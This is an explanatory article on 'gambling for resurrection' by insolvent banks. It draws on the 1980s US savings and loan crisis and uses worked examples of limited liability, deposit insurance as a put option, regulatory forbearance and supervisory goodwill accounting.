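# Gambling for Resurrection in Finance, and Which Remedies Carry Over to AI

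## What gambling for resurrection means

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet with poor average returns because only a large win can save the bettor and because other people bear most of the loss. Economists mostly use the phrase about banks. A clear case occurred in Maryland in the first half of the 1980s, when insiders' fraud gradually wiped out the owners' stake in several large savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took savings deposits and made home loans. The thrifts stayed open and offered high interest rates to attract new deposits, which a state-sponsored fund insured. They lent the money to speculative property developers. If enough of the projects had succeeded, the thrifts might have become sound businesses again. Instead, the insurance fund failed in May 1985 and taxpayers covered the losses. The economist Edward Kane (1989) reconstructed these events from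 court and legislative records in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*. He found that state examiners had uncovered many irregularities, but the thrifts had kept growing.

### How a bank can be broke and still have cash

A bank's assets are its cash and the loans it has made. Against these it owes money, mostly to depositors. Whatever remains after subtracting the debts from the assets is equity (also net worth, or capital), and it belongs to the owners. Banks work with very little of it. American thrifts had tangible equity of 5.3 percent of their assets in 1980, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the federal agency that insures deposits at American banks. So an invented bank with 5 percent is about right for illustration. Here it is before and after its loans lose $10 million of their value:

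| $ millions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 5 |
| Loans | 95 | 85 |
| Total assets | 100 | 90 |
| Deposits owed | 95 | 95 |
| Equity | 5 | −5 |

In the "after" column the bank is insolvent: it owes more than its assets are worth. Note that the cash has not moved.

A lender can take this loss even when its borrowers keep paying. Interest rates rose steeply at the start of the 1980s, which reduced the value of old mortgages. In the FDIC history's example, a $100,000 loan paying 8 percent might then be worth only $80,000, because a buyer could earn more on a new loan. The thrift still owed the $100,000 deposit that had funded the loan, so it was $20,000 short.

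An insolvent bank can look healthy to its customers because it still has cash. Mortgage payments arrive in cash every month, while most of the interest owed to savers is credited to their accounts and left there. For this reason, Roger Mehle, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, thought the thrifts of the early 1980s had no serious problem. The FDIC history records a wider view at the time that a thrift with enough cash to operate should stay open. But the credited interest is still a debt, so a bank that credits more interest than its assets earn becomes more insolvent every month.

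It also gets harder to climb out. Gillian Garcia (1988), in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One*, gives the condition. Let *A* be the value of the assets, *L* the debts, *r* the rate of return on the assets and *c* the rate paid on the debts. The bank makes a profit only if

*r* > *c* × *L*/*A*.

For a solvent bank, *L*/*A* is below one, so earning slightly more on loans than it pays on deposits is more than enough to cover its interest. Suppose the bank in the table pays 8 percent on its deposits, or $7.6 million a year. Before the loss, it needed to earn 7.6 percent on its assets to cover that interest (ignoring wages and rent). After the loss, it needs about 8.4 percent, more than it pays its depositors, just to keep its shortfall from growing. Higher returns generally come with higher risk, so an insolvent bank that wants to recover without outside help has a reason to consider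 riskier loans even before we consider anyone's motives.

Conversely, a bank with good loans can run short of cash if many depositors want their money on the same day, because it can't turn thirty-year mortgages into cash that quickly. Such a bank is illiquid, and the usual remedy is a loan from the central bank against good collateral. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's job is to keep a mere shortage of cash from closing a bank, so Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, treats negative net worth as the more relevant kind of insolvency.

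An outsider may not be able to tell which is which from published accounts. Accountants of the period generally recorded a loan at the price the bank originally paid, so the bank in the "after" column could keep reporting loans of $95 million and equity of $5 million. Kane describes how a bank could even report an improvement by selling the assets that had gained value, booking the profit, and keeping the ones that had lost value on its books at their old price.

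### Who is left with the loss

Someone other than the owners has to bear the missing $5 million in the table. The owners have already lost their original $5 million, and limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, protects everything else they have. The rule is useful because big companies need money from many investors, and few people would buy a small stake in a company run by strangers if its debts could cost them their homes.

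Limited liability leaves lenders exposed, but as Akerlof and Romer (1993) point out in *Looting*, people will not keep lending on terms that let borrowers exploit them. Where private lending continues, the lender must be protected by collateral, the borrower's reputation, or covenants (clauses in the loan contract that restrict what the borrower may do). Depositors have a cruder protection, which is to withdraw their money.

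Deposit insurance takes away most of their reason to do so. It is a guarantee, usually from the government, that depositors will get their money back, up to a limit, if a bank fails. In the United States the limit rose from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980. The case for it is strong. A retired teacher with a savings account can't audit a bank, and having ten thousand depositors each try would be wasteful, so one insurer checks the bank for all of them. Insurance also gives people less reason to join a run on a sound bank if the central bank is too timid to rescue it, as the Federal Reserve was in the 1930s.

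The drawback of deposit insurance is that insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does. Kane notes that insured thrifts could borrow at roughly the rate the US Treasury paid and put the money into risky assets. Without the insurance, their lenders would have charged far more.

The general name for this problem is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. It doesn't imply bad character, and any worthwhile insurance creates some of it. Private insurers limit it by leaving customers with a share of the loss. Kane observes that taxpayers chose deductibles when they insured their own cars, yet they back an almost complete guarantee of bank deposits.

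The owners of a healthy bank bear its first losses, up to $5 million in the "before" column, which gives them a decent reason to be careful. In the "after" column that $5 million is already gone, so another loss would cost them nothing, but they would still profit from a big enough win.

### Why insolvency does not close a bank

When a firm's equity falls below zero, someone has to notice, and then someone with the power to act has to use it, because nothing happens automatically.

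An ordinary company's creditors watch it and can step in themselves. Their covenants typically let them call in the loan or take over the business unless the shareholders quickly put in new money. A bank's creditors are mostly depositors, who can stop watching because their deposits are insured, so officials have to do the job instead. Before an American thrift could go into receivership, the government body that had granted its charter had to find it insolvent. For federally chartered thrifts, this was the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran the industry's insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). Before the Bank Board could put the FSLIC in charge of a state-chartered thrift, it ordinarily needed written agreement from the state's regulators, or else had to wait 90 days for an answer, according to *Thrift Failures* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors,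 the GAO.

Officials could also choose how to measure insolvency. Kane distinguishes economic insolvency, which compares assets and debts at market value, from accounting insolvency, which uses the figures in the books. The legal test was looser than either, since regulators could recognize some gains early and put off some losses. In practice, they tended to check whether a thrift could pay that month's bills, which it usually could with a loan from a federal bank. A thrift could therefore remain legally solvent for years while it was economically insolvent.

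Regulators sometimes noticed the problem but failed to act on it. Examiners in Ohio found in 1980 that Home State Savings Bank had lent far too much to a single securities firm, E.S.M. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong and immediate action. Successive state superintendents instead settled for agreements that Home State's managers ignored, and kept approving new branches. By the time the bank closed in March 1985, its losses on E.S.M. had reached $145 million.

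Economists call a regulator's decision to let a weak or insolvent institution stay open *forbearance*, and it was common. Garcia, who worked at the GAO, reports that 222 thrifts were insolvent by standard accounting at the end of 1982. Four years later 145 of them were still operating, and 80 of those were still insolvent. (Which means 65 were not. Waiting did sometimes work, or at least the books said so.)

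### The phrase, and the zombies

By 1993 the idea had several nicknames. Akerlof and Romer list "gambling on resurrection" alongside "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football". Garcia writes of insolvent thrifts that "go for broke". Kane reports a comparison with the "Hail Mary" pass, a very long throw that an American football team tries when it is behind and has few plays left.

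Unlike the coin toss, the football names convey a time limit. A team losing with seconds to go doesn't mind whether it loses by three points or ten, and it has no time for a gradual recovery. An insolvent bank is in much the same position, because it needs a big win before the regulator steps in.

Someone who owns no shares can have the same lopsided incentive as a shareholder. Kane compares the managers of failing thrifts to minor-league versions of Lee Iacocca, the executive famous for reviving the carmaker Chrysler. They would be heroes if a long shot succeeded, and their careers would be hardly worse off than before if the thrift failed.

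The origin of "zombie" is clearer. The term goes back to *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987), an article whose full title includes "zombie" S&Ls (savings and loans) and which describes an industry split into "the living and the living dead". Kane later explained the image through George Romero's horror films, in which corpses get up, feed on the living and turn their victims into more zombies. Similarly, insolvent thrifts bid up the interest rates that sound ones had to pay for deposits, and so helped to ruin them.

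A zombie bank is an insolvent bank that keeps operating because government support reassures its creditors. Such a bank may or may not gamble, but accounts of the 1980s often discuss zombie banks and gambling together, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found that distressed banks generally reduced their risks in two periods of crisis, so a weak balance sheet alone is poor evidence that a bank is gambling.

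### What does not count

Much risky behavior is not gambling for resurrection. Someone who puts their own savings into a restaurant may be making a terrible bet, but they will bear the whole loss if it fails, so they have every reason to consider the odds beforehand. The same is mostly true of a well-capitalized bank that makes a risky loan, because its owners take the first losses.

Fraud for gain also differs from gambling for resurrection. Akerlof and Romer use the word *looting* for owners who take more out of a firm than it is worth and leave the creditors or the insurer with the loss. A looter can profit without winning a bet, or even making one. Looting and gambling can occur in the same institution, as they did in Maryland, where fraud emptied thrifts that were also lending speculatively.

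An honest rescue plan can be hard to tell apart from gambling for resurrection. Suppose a thrift in 1982 was insolvent only because interest rates had risen, and its managers proposed to hold their old mortgages until rates fell. They too were betting with the insurer's money. Rates did fall sharply, and by 1983 many traditional thrifts were profitable again. A plan is an honest rescue if it would still be worth trying for someone who had to bear the losses as well as the gains. The outcome doesn't settle this, because bad bets sometimes win.

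The type of investment doesn't settle whether a bank is gambling either. Garcia found that insolvent thrifts held more land and development loans than solvent ones, both across the country and in four of the five worst-hit states, which is consistent with gambling. But Garcia also warns against judging an asset's risk apart from the rest of the portfolio, and suggests that thrifts new to this lending may just have been bad at it. A better test is whether anyone will put in new money of their own. Kane says the simplest cure for an insolvent bank is for private investors to voluntarily supply enough capital to bring it back up to standard. If they have seen the real books and will lose their money should the plan fail, their willingness to invest is some evidence that the odds are good. A refusal is weaker evidence that the odds are bad, because investors can be wrong or short of cash.

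### Three conditions

For a gamble of this kind to go ahead and keep going, three things have to be in place.

Gambling for resurrection requires a limit on the bettor's losses, beyond which someone else bears them. Limited liability sets that limit for shareholders. For a manager who expects to lose the job anyway, a failed bet can't make their career prospects much worse.

The bettor must also have continued access to stakes. A person with no assets and no credit has no more money to lose, but also has nothing to bet with. Most insolvent companies end up close to that position once their lenders realize they are insolvent. An insured bank doesn't, because it can attract new deposits by advertising a higher interest rate.

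The bettor must also be able to gamble without being stopped, either because nobody with the power to intervene knows what is going on or because those who know prefer to wait.

Losing any one of these conditions can end the gamble. In March 1985, Home State's shareholders still had limited liability, and state officials had put up with the bank for five years. But its depositors had begun to hear about the losses, and they forced it to close by lining up to withdraw their money.

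## Why owners with little left to lose prefer a bad bet

Limited liability can make a terrible bet attractive to an owner, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how. Take an invented bank that owes its creditors 100 (all amounts here are in millions of dollars). Before the debts fall due, the owner can make one bet. With probability 0.2 the bet adds 24 to the bank's assets, and with probability 0.8 it takes 26 away. On average it loses 16:

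0.2 × 24 − 0.8 × 26 = −16.

Assume for now that the owner wants the highest average payoff, with no regulator, no reputation to protect and no charter value (the future profit an owner would lose if the bank closed). Even then, an owner who had to cover every loss would turn this bet down.

### The same bet with assets of 110 and of 96

Say the bank has assets of 110. If the owner declines the bet, they pay the creditors 100 and keep 10 for certain. If they bet and win, the assets rise to 134, which leaves 34 after the debts. If they bet and lose, the assets fall to 84, the creditors take everything, and the owner gets nothing. Betting is therefore worth 0.2 × 34, or 6.8, on average, which is less than 10, so the owner declines.

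Now suppose bad loans have cut the assets to 96. If the owner declines the bet, the owner gets nothing, because the debts exceed the assets. A win would raise the assets to 120 and leave the owner 20, while a loss would still leave the owner with nothing. Betting is worth 0.2 × 20, or 4, and declining is worth 0, so the owner takes the bet.

The odds and the stakes are the same in both cases. Here is who gets what when the assets start at 96:

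| | No bet | Bet wins (0.2) | Bet loses (0.8) | Average with bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Creditors | 96 | 100 | 70 | 76 |
| Total | 96 | 120 | 70 | 80 |

Without the bet, the creditors get 4 less than the bank owes them, and with it they get 24 less on average. Their extra loss of 20 is five times the owner's gain of 4, and the other 16 goes to no one.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the general version of this calculation. When a firm switches to a worse and riskier project, shareholders gain the value transferred from lenders, minus the fall in the value of the whole firm. Here that is 20 − 16 = 4. The owner can therefore profit from even a very wasteful project, as long as the transfer is larger than that loss.

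### The break-even point

Somewhere between 96 and 110 the owner's answer changes. Call the bank's current assets *S*, and take the case where the bank is still solvent, so that declining leaves the owner *S* − 100. Winning leaves *S* + 24 − 100, which is *S* − 76. If losing would wipe the owner out, the owner bets when

0.2 × (*S* − 76) > *S* − 100,

which simplifies to *S* < 106. At exactly 106, both choices are worth 6.

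A bank with assets of 105 is solvent by any honest measure, and its owner has 5 to lose. Betting is still the better choice for them, at 5.8 on average. A regulator who waited for insolvency would arrive too late to prevent this, which is one argument for closing banks before insolvency. Equity of 6 on assets of 106 is about 5.7 percent, slightly more than American thrifts had in 1980. (The bet is invented, so the coincidence means little.)

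The bet also stops being useful to the owner below 76, because even a win would leave the bank unable to pay its debts. The owner would then need a bet with a larger prize and a lower chance of winning. An owner who starts at 96 and loses ends up at 70 and needs such a bet, which is one way repeated bets grow.

The general rule is that the owner gambles when

*p*(*H* − *D*) > max(*S* − *D*, 0).

Here *p* is the probability of winning, *H* is the value of the assets after a win, *D* is the bank's debt, and *S* is the value of the assets if the owner declines. The left side is the owner's average payoff from betting. The right side is what they keep by declining, which can't be less than zero. The rule covers bets where a win leaves the bank solvent and a loss leaves the owner with nothing.

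For a solvent bank, the rule rearranges to

*S* < *pH* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

Someone who bore all the losses would make nearly the same calculation. They would also compare *S* with an average of the winning and losing outcomes, but they would use the true value of the assets after a loss where the owner uses *D*. With assets of 105, a loss leaves 79, and the bet is worth 89 on average. The owner counts a loss as leaving 100, because the creditors bear any shortfall below that, and so values the bet at 105.8.

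Risk becomes gradually more attractive as a firm's debt grows. In *Agency Models of Capital Structure*, a set of lecture notes, a firm chooses between a safe project and a risky one that is equally likely to pay any amount from 0 to 100, so 50 on average. A firm without debts should take the safe project whenever it pays more than 50. For a firm that owes *D*, the cut-off is 50 + *D*²/200, which is 52 if it owes 20 and 68 if it owes 60. The firm that owes 60 would therefore turn down a certain 67, which would repay every creditor in full, for a gamble that pays 50 on average.

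Banks borrow far more relative to their assets than other firms do. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reports that debts averaged over 90 percent of assets in its sample of American banks, compared with 52 percent in a study of non-financial firms. Other things equal, a bank is therefore much closer to its break-even point.

### Equity as a call option

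A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, pointed out that the shareholders of an indebted company hold the equivalent of a call option on its assets. In effect, the lenders own the assets, and the shareholders can buy them back by repaying the debt. On the due date, the shareholders repay if the assets are worth more than the debt and otherwise walk away. Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, developed the idea into a method for valuing a company's bonds.

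An option is worth more when the asset it covers is more volatile. If a firm has assets of 96 and debts of 100, a fair coin flip that moves the assets up or down by 10 is worth 3 to the owner, because heads leaves 6 after the debts and tails leaves nothing. If the flip moves the assets by 30 instead, heads leaves 26, tails still leaves nothing, and the flip is worth 13. The assets average 96 in both cases, but the wider spread raises the owner's best outcome without making the worst one any worse.

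To price an option exactly, Black and Scholes showed that a suitable mix of an asset and options on it, adjusted continuously, carries no risk. Such a mix must earn the same return as a safe loan, or traders could make easy money from the difference. That condition leads to a single formula, which for a company's equity is

*E* = *V* × N(*d*₁) − *D* × e^(−*rT*) × N(*d*₂),

where

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

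*E* and *V* are the values today of the equity and the assets, and *D* is the debt, due in *T* years. The safe interest rate is *r*, and σ is the volatility of the assets, the standard deviation of their yearly return. N(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*. Roughly, the first term is the value of the assets in the cases where the owners repay, and the second is the cost of repaying in those cases.

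If a bank has assets of 96 and debts of 100 due in a year, and the interest rate is zero, its equity is worth 2.2 when the volatility of its assets is 10 percent and 6.0 when it is 20 percent. The bank is insolvent in both cases, but its shares still have value because the assets might recover before the debt falls due.

Delay also raises the value of the owners' equity. With interest at zero, quadrupling the time to repayment has the same effect in the formula as doubling the volatility. If the bank with 10 percent volatility gets four years to repay instead of one, its equity rises from 2.2 to 6.0. The owners of an insolvent thrift can therefore gain from forbearance even if its loans stay the same.

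The formula assumes steady volatility and a single debt due on a single day. Carr (2006), in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*, suggests that this simple treatment of debt may be the main reason analysts were slow to adopt Merton's version. The formula also holds the current value of the assets fixed while the volatility changes, so it shows why owners like fair bets with a wide spread. The bet in the worked example is worse than fair because it cuts the average value of the assets from 96 to 80. Jensen and Meckling warn that the formula does not strictly apply when the owners' choices change the total value of the firm. Their sum of transfer and waste still applies in that case.

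### Deposit insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, used option pricing to value the guarantee behind bank deposits. When an insured bank fails, the insurer pays the depositors and takes over the assets. The guarantee therefore works like a put option, as if the bank could sell its assets to the insurer for the full amount of its deposits, however little the assets were worth.

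If all the debts in the worked example are insured deposits, the insurer takes the creditors' place and bears their losses. With assets of 96, it pays 4 if the owner declines. If the owner bets, it pays nothing after a win and 30 after a loss, which averages 24. The option formulas give the same pattern for fair bets, again with one year to run and no interest:

| Volatility of assets | Value of the owner's equity | Cost of the guarantee |
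|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 13.6 | 17.6 |

The guarantee always costs the insurer 4 more than the equity is worth, because the bank started 4 short. So every dollar the owner gains from extra volatility costs the insurer another dollar.

The guarantee also gives owners a reason not to make a weak bank safer. As Ben-David and colleagues note, a distressed bank that reduces its debts relative to its assets reduces the value of its deposit insurance. Suppose the owner of the bank with assets of 96 could put in 3 of their own money, which the bank would turn into 5 for certain. The assets would rise to 101, leaving the owner with 1 after the debts. The investment creates 2, but the owner loses 2 and the insurer saves 4. The owner will therefore refuse an investment that is certain to make money, despite accepting a bet that destroys 16. *Agency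 Models of Capital Structure* traces this second problem, debt overhang, to a 1977 paper by the economist Stewart Myers.

### Why ordinary lenders charge for the risk

Lenders who understand this incentive should protect themselves. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in only $10,000. They compare such an owner to someone who plays poker with borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of their own.

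Lenders can respond by paying less for the firm's promise to repay. Suppose an entrepreneur owns a firm with assets of 104 and no debts. The entrepreneur sells lenders the firm's promise to repay 100 and keeps the proceeds outside the firm. If the lenders trust the entrepreneur not to gamble, they pay 100 (ignoring interest). The entrepreneur then has 100 in cash and a stake worth 4, or 104 in total.

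But 104 is below the break-even point of 106. Once the entrepreneur has the cash, the bet is worth 5.6 to them, so they will take it. The lenders would then get 100 after a win and 78 after a loss, or 82.4 on average. Lenders who expect this pay only 82.4 for the promise. The entrepreneur ends up with 82.4 + 5.6 = 88, which is 16 less than before. The entrepreneur therefore bears the whole cost of the bet up front.

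An entrepreneur who could credibly promise not to gamble would therefore gain from doing so, as long as the promise cost less than 16. Jensen and Meckling explain much of what appears in loan contracts this way. Borrowers accept covenants that limit their dividends, restrict new debt or require a certain amount of working capital. They may also pay an outside auditor to check their accounts, because they can often produce the figures more cheaply than their lenders could.

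Black and Scholes explain why dividends get special attention with an extreme case, in which a company sells everything it owns and pays the proceeds to its shareholders, leaving the lenders with a claim on an empty firm. Even a modest dividend moves value from lenders to shareholders, though normally very little. New debt of equal rank can do similar harm if the company uses the money to buy back its shares, because the old lenders must then share the remaining assets with the new ones.

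Covenants can't rule out every bad bet. Jensen and Meckling think fully protecting lenders would take terms covering most of what a firm does, including the riskiness of each project, so lenders would almost have to run the business themselves. Strict terms can also stop a firm from doing something sensible that nobody foresaw when writing the contract.

The finance scholars Eugene Fama and Merton Miller argued in 1972 that such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, since a good investment usually helps both shareholders and lenders. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. Fama and Miller have a point about firms far from insolvency, because the owner with assets of 110 declines the bet even without a covenant.

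### Why insured depositors do not

Insured depositors get their 100 whether the bet wins or loses, so they don't mark the promise down to 82.4 or ask for covenants. If the entrepreneur with assets of 104 could sell the same promise as an insured deposit, they would receive the full 100 and still take the bet, for a total of 105.6, which is 1.6 more than they started with. The insurer would lose 17.6 on average, which is the sum of the entrepreneur's gain and the 16 that the bet destroys.

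When lenders are uninsured, gambling is a bad plan for an owner who hasn't borrowed yet, though it may become tempting after borrowing. With insured deposits, gambling can be a good plan from the start.

The insurer could, in principle, do the lenders' job. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Buser, Chen and Kane, which argued that banks pay for deposit insurance openly through premiums and implicitly through the restrictions that come with it. The premium works like a lender's interest, and the restrictions like covenants. In the example, a premium of 17.6 would put the whole cost back on the entrepreneur, but a flat premium would not, because a careful bank would pay as much as one that gambles.

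### Models in which limited liability lowers risk

Some recent work reaches the opposite conclusion. *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* (Barik and Chakrabarty, 2025) models a bank that divides its money between a safe account and a risky bond. When the model includes limited liability, the bank holds less of the risky bond for at least part of the period. If that result were general, the worked example would be an exception.

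The result depends on a substitution. Barik and Chakrabarty first define the owner's payoff under limited liability as the larger of the bank's final wealth *X* and a bankruptcy level *F*. Like an option, this payoff rewards risk, because gains count in full and losses stop at *F*. To get an exact solution, however, they replace it with the closest-fitting power of *X*, which is *X*^0.1821 in their numerical example, where the bank starts with wealth of 1 and *F* is 0.75. Each extra dollar adds less to this function than the one before, which is the standard way to represent a person who dislikes risk. Their bank without limited liability maximizes average wealth, so it is indifferent to risk. The bank with limited liability therefore takes less risk because the substituted function makes it more cautious.

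Replacing the original payoff with the approximation removes the feature of limited liability that makes gambling attractive. Suppose the bank is at 0.75, right on the floor, and is offered a fair coin flip to win or lose 0.2. Under the original payoff, the flip gives 0.95 or 0.75, an average of 0.85, so the bank should accept. Under the approximation, the flip scores 0.944 and standing still scores 0.949, so the bank should refuse.

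The earlier paper *Does Limited Liability Reduce Leveraged Risk?* (Barik and Chakrabarty, 2022) keeps the floor but has a different problem. One of its results is sound: limited liability makes a given profit target easier to reach, so a bank that wants to reach it with as little risk as possible can take less risk. But the owner of the bank with assets of 96 is trying to get some money out, not to keep the bank safe.

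The paper's other main result concerns banks that maximize profit within a cap on risk. Its proof shows that a bank without limited liability picks loans with an average return at least as high as a bank with limited liability would. The paper then assumes that higher average returns come with higher risk, and concludes that the bank without limited liability must hold the riskier loans. That assumption fails in gambling for resurrection, where the owner accepts more risk and a lower average return. With assets of 96, an owner who bore every loss would keep the 96, while an owner with limited liability would take the bet and hold assets worth 80 on average. By the paper's reasoning, the bet would count as the safer choice because its average return is lower.

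## How insolvent thrifts were kept open and funded

Unlike the bank in the worked example, which became insolvent through bad loans, most of the American thrifts that became insolvent between 1979 and 1982 had borrowers who paid on time. Their trouble came from funding decades-long, fixed-rate loans with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice.

### How the capital disappeared

When Congress created deposit insurance for thrifts in 1934, it confined them to fixed-rate home mortgages. These limits stayed largely in place until 1980 (Starbuck and Pant 1996, *Trying to Help S&Ls*). The economist Irwin Friend pointed out in 1969 that a rise in interest rates could leave thrifts paying more for deposits than they earned on old loans.

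In October 1979 the Federal Reserve announced that it would put less emphasis on keeping short-term interest rates steady, because it wanted to bring inflation down. Rates soared, and the rate on three-month loans to the US government peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981, according to *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Figures that Kane collected show that the average rate thrifts paid on deposits rose as a result, from 6.5 percent in 1978 to 11.3 percent in late 1981. A $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent still brought in $8,000 a year, but the deposits that funded it now cost about $11,300.

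The industry made $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. The FDIC history gives the damage at the end of each year:

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible capital ($ billions) | 32 | 25 | 4 |
| Tangible capital as a share of assets | 5.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Insolvent thrifts | 43 | 112 | 415 |
| Assets of insolvent thrifts ($ billions) | 0.4 | 28.5 | 220.0 |
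| Insurer's reserves ($ billions) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Tangible capital excludes goodwill, an accounting entry explained below, so the table shows 415 insolvent thrifts in 1982, while standard accounting showed only 222. Both counts understated insolvency because thrifts could still list old mortgages at their original value. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that, at market prices, the rise in interest rates had wiped out the whole industry's net worth.

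Starbuck and Pant doubt that thrifts were in such bad shape. They calculate that the average thrift would have become insolvent at market value if interest rates had reached 106 percent of the rate on its loans, and say that this ratio peaked at 103 percent in 1981. But their 103 percent compares the cost of new deposits with the return on old loans. The market value of an old mortgage depends on the rate on new mortgages, which had risen much further.

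### How the capital came back on paper

Between 1980 and 1982, 118 thrift failures cost the insurer about $3.5 billion, compared with $306 million for all the failures of the previous 45 years. Regulators also arranged 259 mergers. That still left the 415 insolvent thrifts, which the Federal Home Loan Bank Board mostly dealt with by changing the rules on capital.

The simplest change was to require less capital. The minimum had been 5 percent of insured accounts. In November 1980 the Bank Board lowered it to 4 percent, and in January 1982 it went down to 3 percent. An older rule lowered the effective minimum further for growing thrifts by letting them calculate it from their average deposits over five years. For example, a thrift with deposits of $100 million for four years and $600 million in the fifth would have an average of $200 million. At 3 percent, it would need $6 million of capital,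 or 1 percent of what it owed depositors. New thrifts also had 20 years to reach the full minimum. According to the FDIC history, a new federal thrift could start with $2 million of capital and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year. A former member of the Bank Board's staff told Starbuck and Pant that "there really was no capital-to-asset requirement" in the 1980s.

The Bank Board also let thrifts postpone losses. If a thrift sold a $100,000 mortgage for $80,000, under ordinary accounting, its capital would fall by $20,000 at once. From September 1981, if the loss came from higher interest rates, the thrift could spread it over ten years. It would deduct $2,000 in the first year and list the other $18,000 as an asset, although no one could buy that asset.

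Income capital certificates, which began the same month, raised a troubled thrift's reported capital, usually without any cash changing hands. The thrift issued the certificates to its insurer, the FSLIC, which occasionally paid cash but more often gave the thrift a note promising to pay later. For example, a thrift with capital of −$5 million might issue $8 million of certificates in exchange for a note. It counted the note as an asset and the certificates as capital, so its reported capital rose to $3 million. The FSLIC might eventually have to pay the $8 million it had promised.

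### Supervisory goodwill

The most important change was to the accounting for mergers. The Bank Board wanted healthy thrifts to take over insolvent ones without asking the FSLIC to cover the shortfall, the amount by which the insolvent thrift's liabilities exceeded its assets. So it let the buyer count the shortfall as an asset, known as supervisory goodwill.

The thrift in the FDIC history's example holds a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent that is now worth only $80,000. A buyer of the thrift records the mortgage at $80,000 but still owes the depositor $100,000. The buyer pays nothing for the thrift but is $20,000 worse off, because it takes on more debt than assets. It records the $20,000 difference as goodwill, which counts as an asset, so the books balance.

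The buyer then has two things to work off. The borrower still owes the full $100,000, so the buyer gradually adds the $20,000 difference to its reported income, usually over about ten years. It also has to write off the goodwill as an expense. Until mid-1982 it had to do this over the same ten years, so the two entries cancelled out. In July 1982 the Bank Board began to allow up to 40 years for the goodwill. With equal yearly amounts, the effect on reported profit is:

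| | Each of years 1–10 | Each of years 11–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the mortgage discount | +$2,000 | 0 |
| Goodwill expense, old rule | −$2,000 | 0 |
| Goodwill expense, new rule | −$500 | −$500 |
| Net effect, old rule | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect, new rule | +$1,500 | −$500 |

Under the new rule, the total over 40 years is also zero, but the buyer reports an extra $15,000 in the first decade and $15,000 less over the next three decades. The more insolvent the acquired thrift, the larger the early boost. The boost brings in no cash, and the mortgage still pays 8 percent.

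Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67 percent of the industry's capital under the Bank Board's rules. Tangible capital fell in 1982 by about five times the year's reported loss, and goodwill probably explains part of that drop. A merger brought the fall in the value of old mortgages onto the books, and the goodwill that offset it didn't count as tangible capital.

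These rules later tied the Bank Board's own hands, because it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under its lenient accounting before it could act. Here is the position at the end of 1984, with the middle row from Garcia and the others from the FDIC history:

| Measure | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Board's accounting rules | 71 | 14.8 |
| Standard accounting | 434 | 101.6 |
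| Tangible capital | 695 | 360.2 |

### The laws of 1980 and 1982

Congress responded to the crisis by loosening the limits that had helped cause it. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began phasing out the legal ceilings on deposit interest and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. It also let federal thrifts lend for land development and construction, and allowed the Bank Board to set the capital minimum as low as 3 percent. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 let thrifts offer accounts that could compete with money market funds, which pool savers' cash in short-term loans. It also removed the limit on how much a thrift could lend against a property's value. Its capital requirement was only "adequate reserves in a form satisfactory to" the insurer.

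There was a decent argument for much of this deregulation. A thrift that had to pay savers market rates needed to earn market rates on its loans, and a wider mix of loans would leave it less exposed to the next rise in interest rates. In *The Savings and Loan Debacle*, Lawrence White, a former member of the Bank Board, blames the original restrictions for the thrifts' difficulties and faults Congress and at least three administrations for taking so long to undo them. He also observes that safety regulation weakened just as the restrictions were lifted.

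Some states went further, partly to keep thrifts from switching to federal charters and taking their fees with them. California had lost many of its largest thrifts this way. From January 1983 it let state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit, although its supervisory staff had shrunk from 178 in 1978 to 44.

The Bank Board also made it easier to own a thrift. Until April 1982, a federal thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and none could hold more than 10 percent. Afterwards, one person could own an entire thrift and pay for it with land instead of cash.

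### Why the money kept coming

An insolvent thrift that accounting rules kept open still needed cash to pay savers who withdrew. Under the old ceilings on deposit rates, savers had good reason to withdraw whenever market rates rose, because money market funds paid more. As the ceilings were removed, an insolvent thrift could keep its deposits by offering higher rates than its competitors.

The higher insurance limit made this much easier on a large scale. Deposit brokers took money from clients and placed it with whichever thrifts paid the highest interest rates, often in certificates of exactly $100,000. A client with $5 million could insure all of it by spreading it over 50 thrifts, instead of the 125 needed under the old limit. Because the deposits were fully insured, the client had little reason to ask whether the thrifts were solvent.

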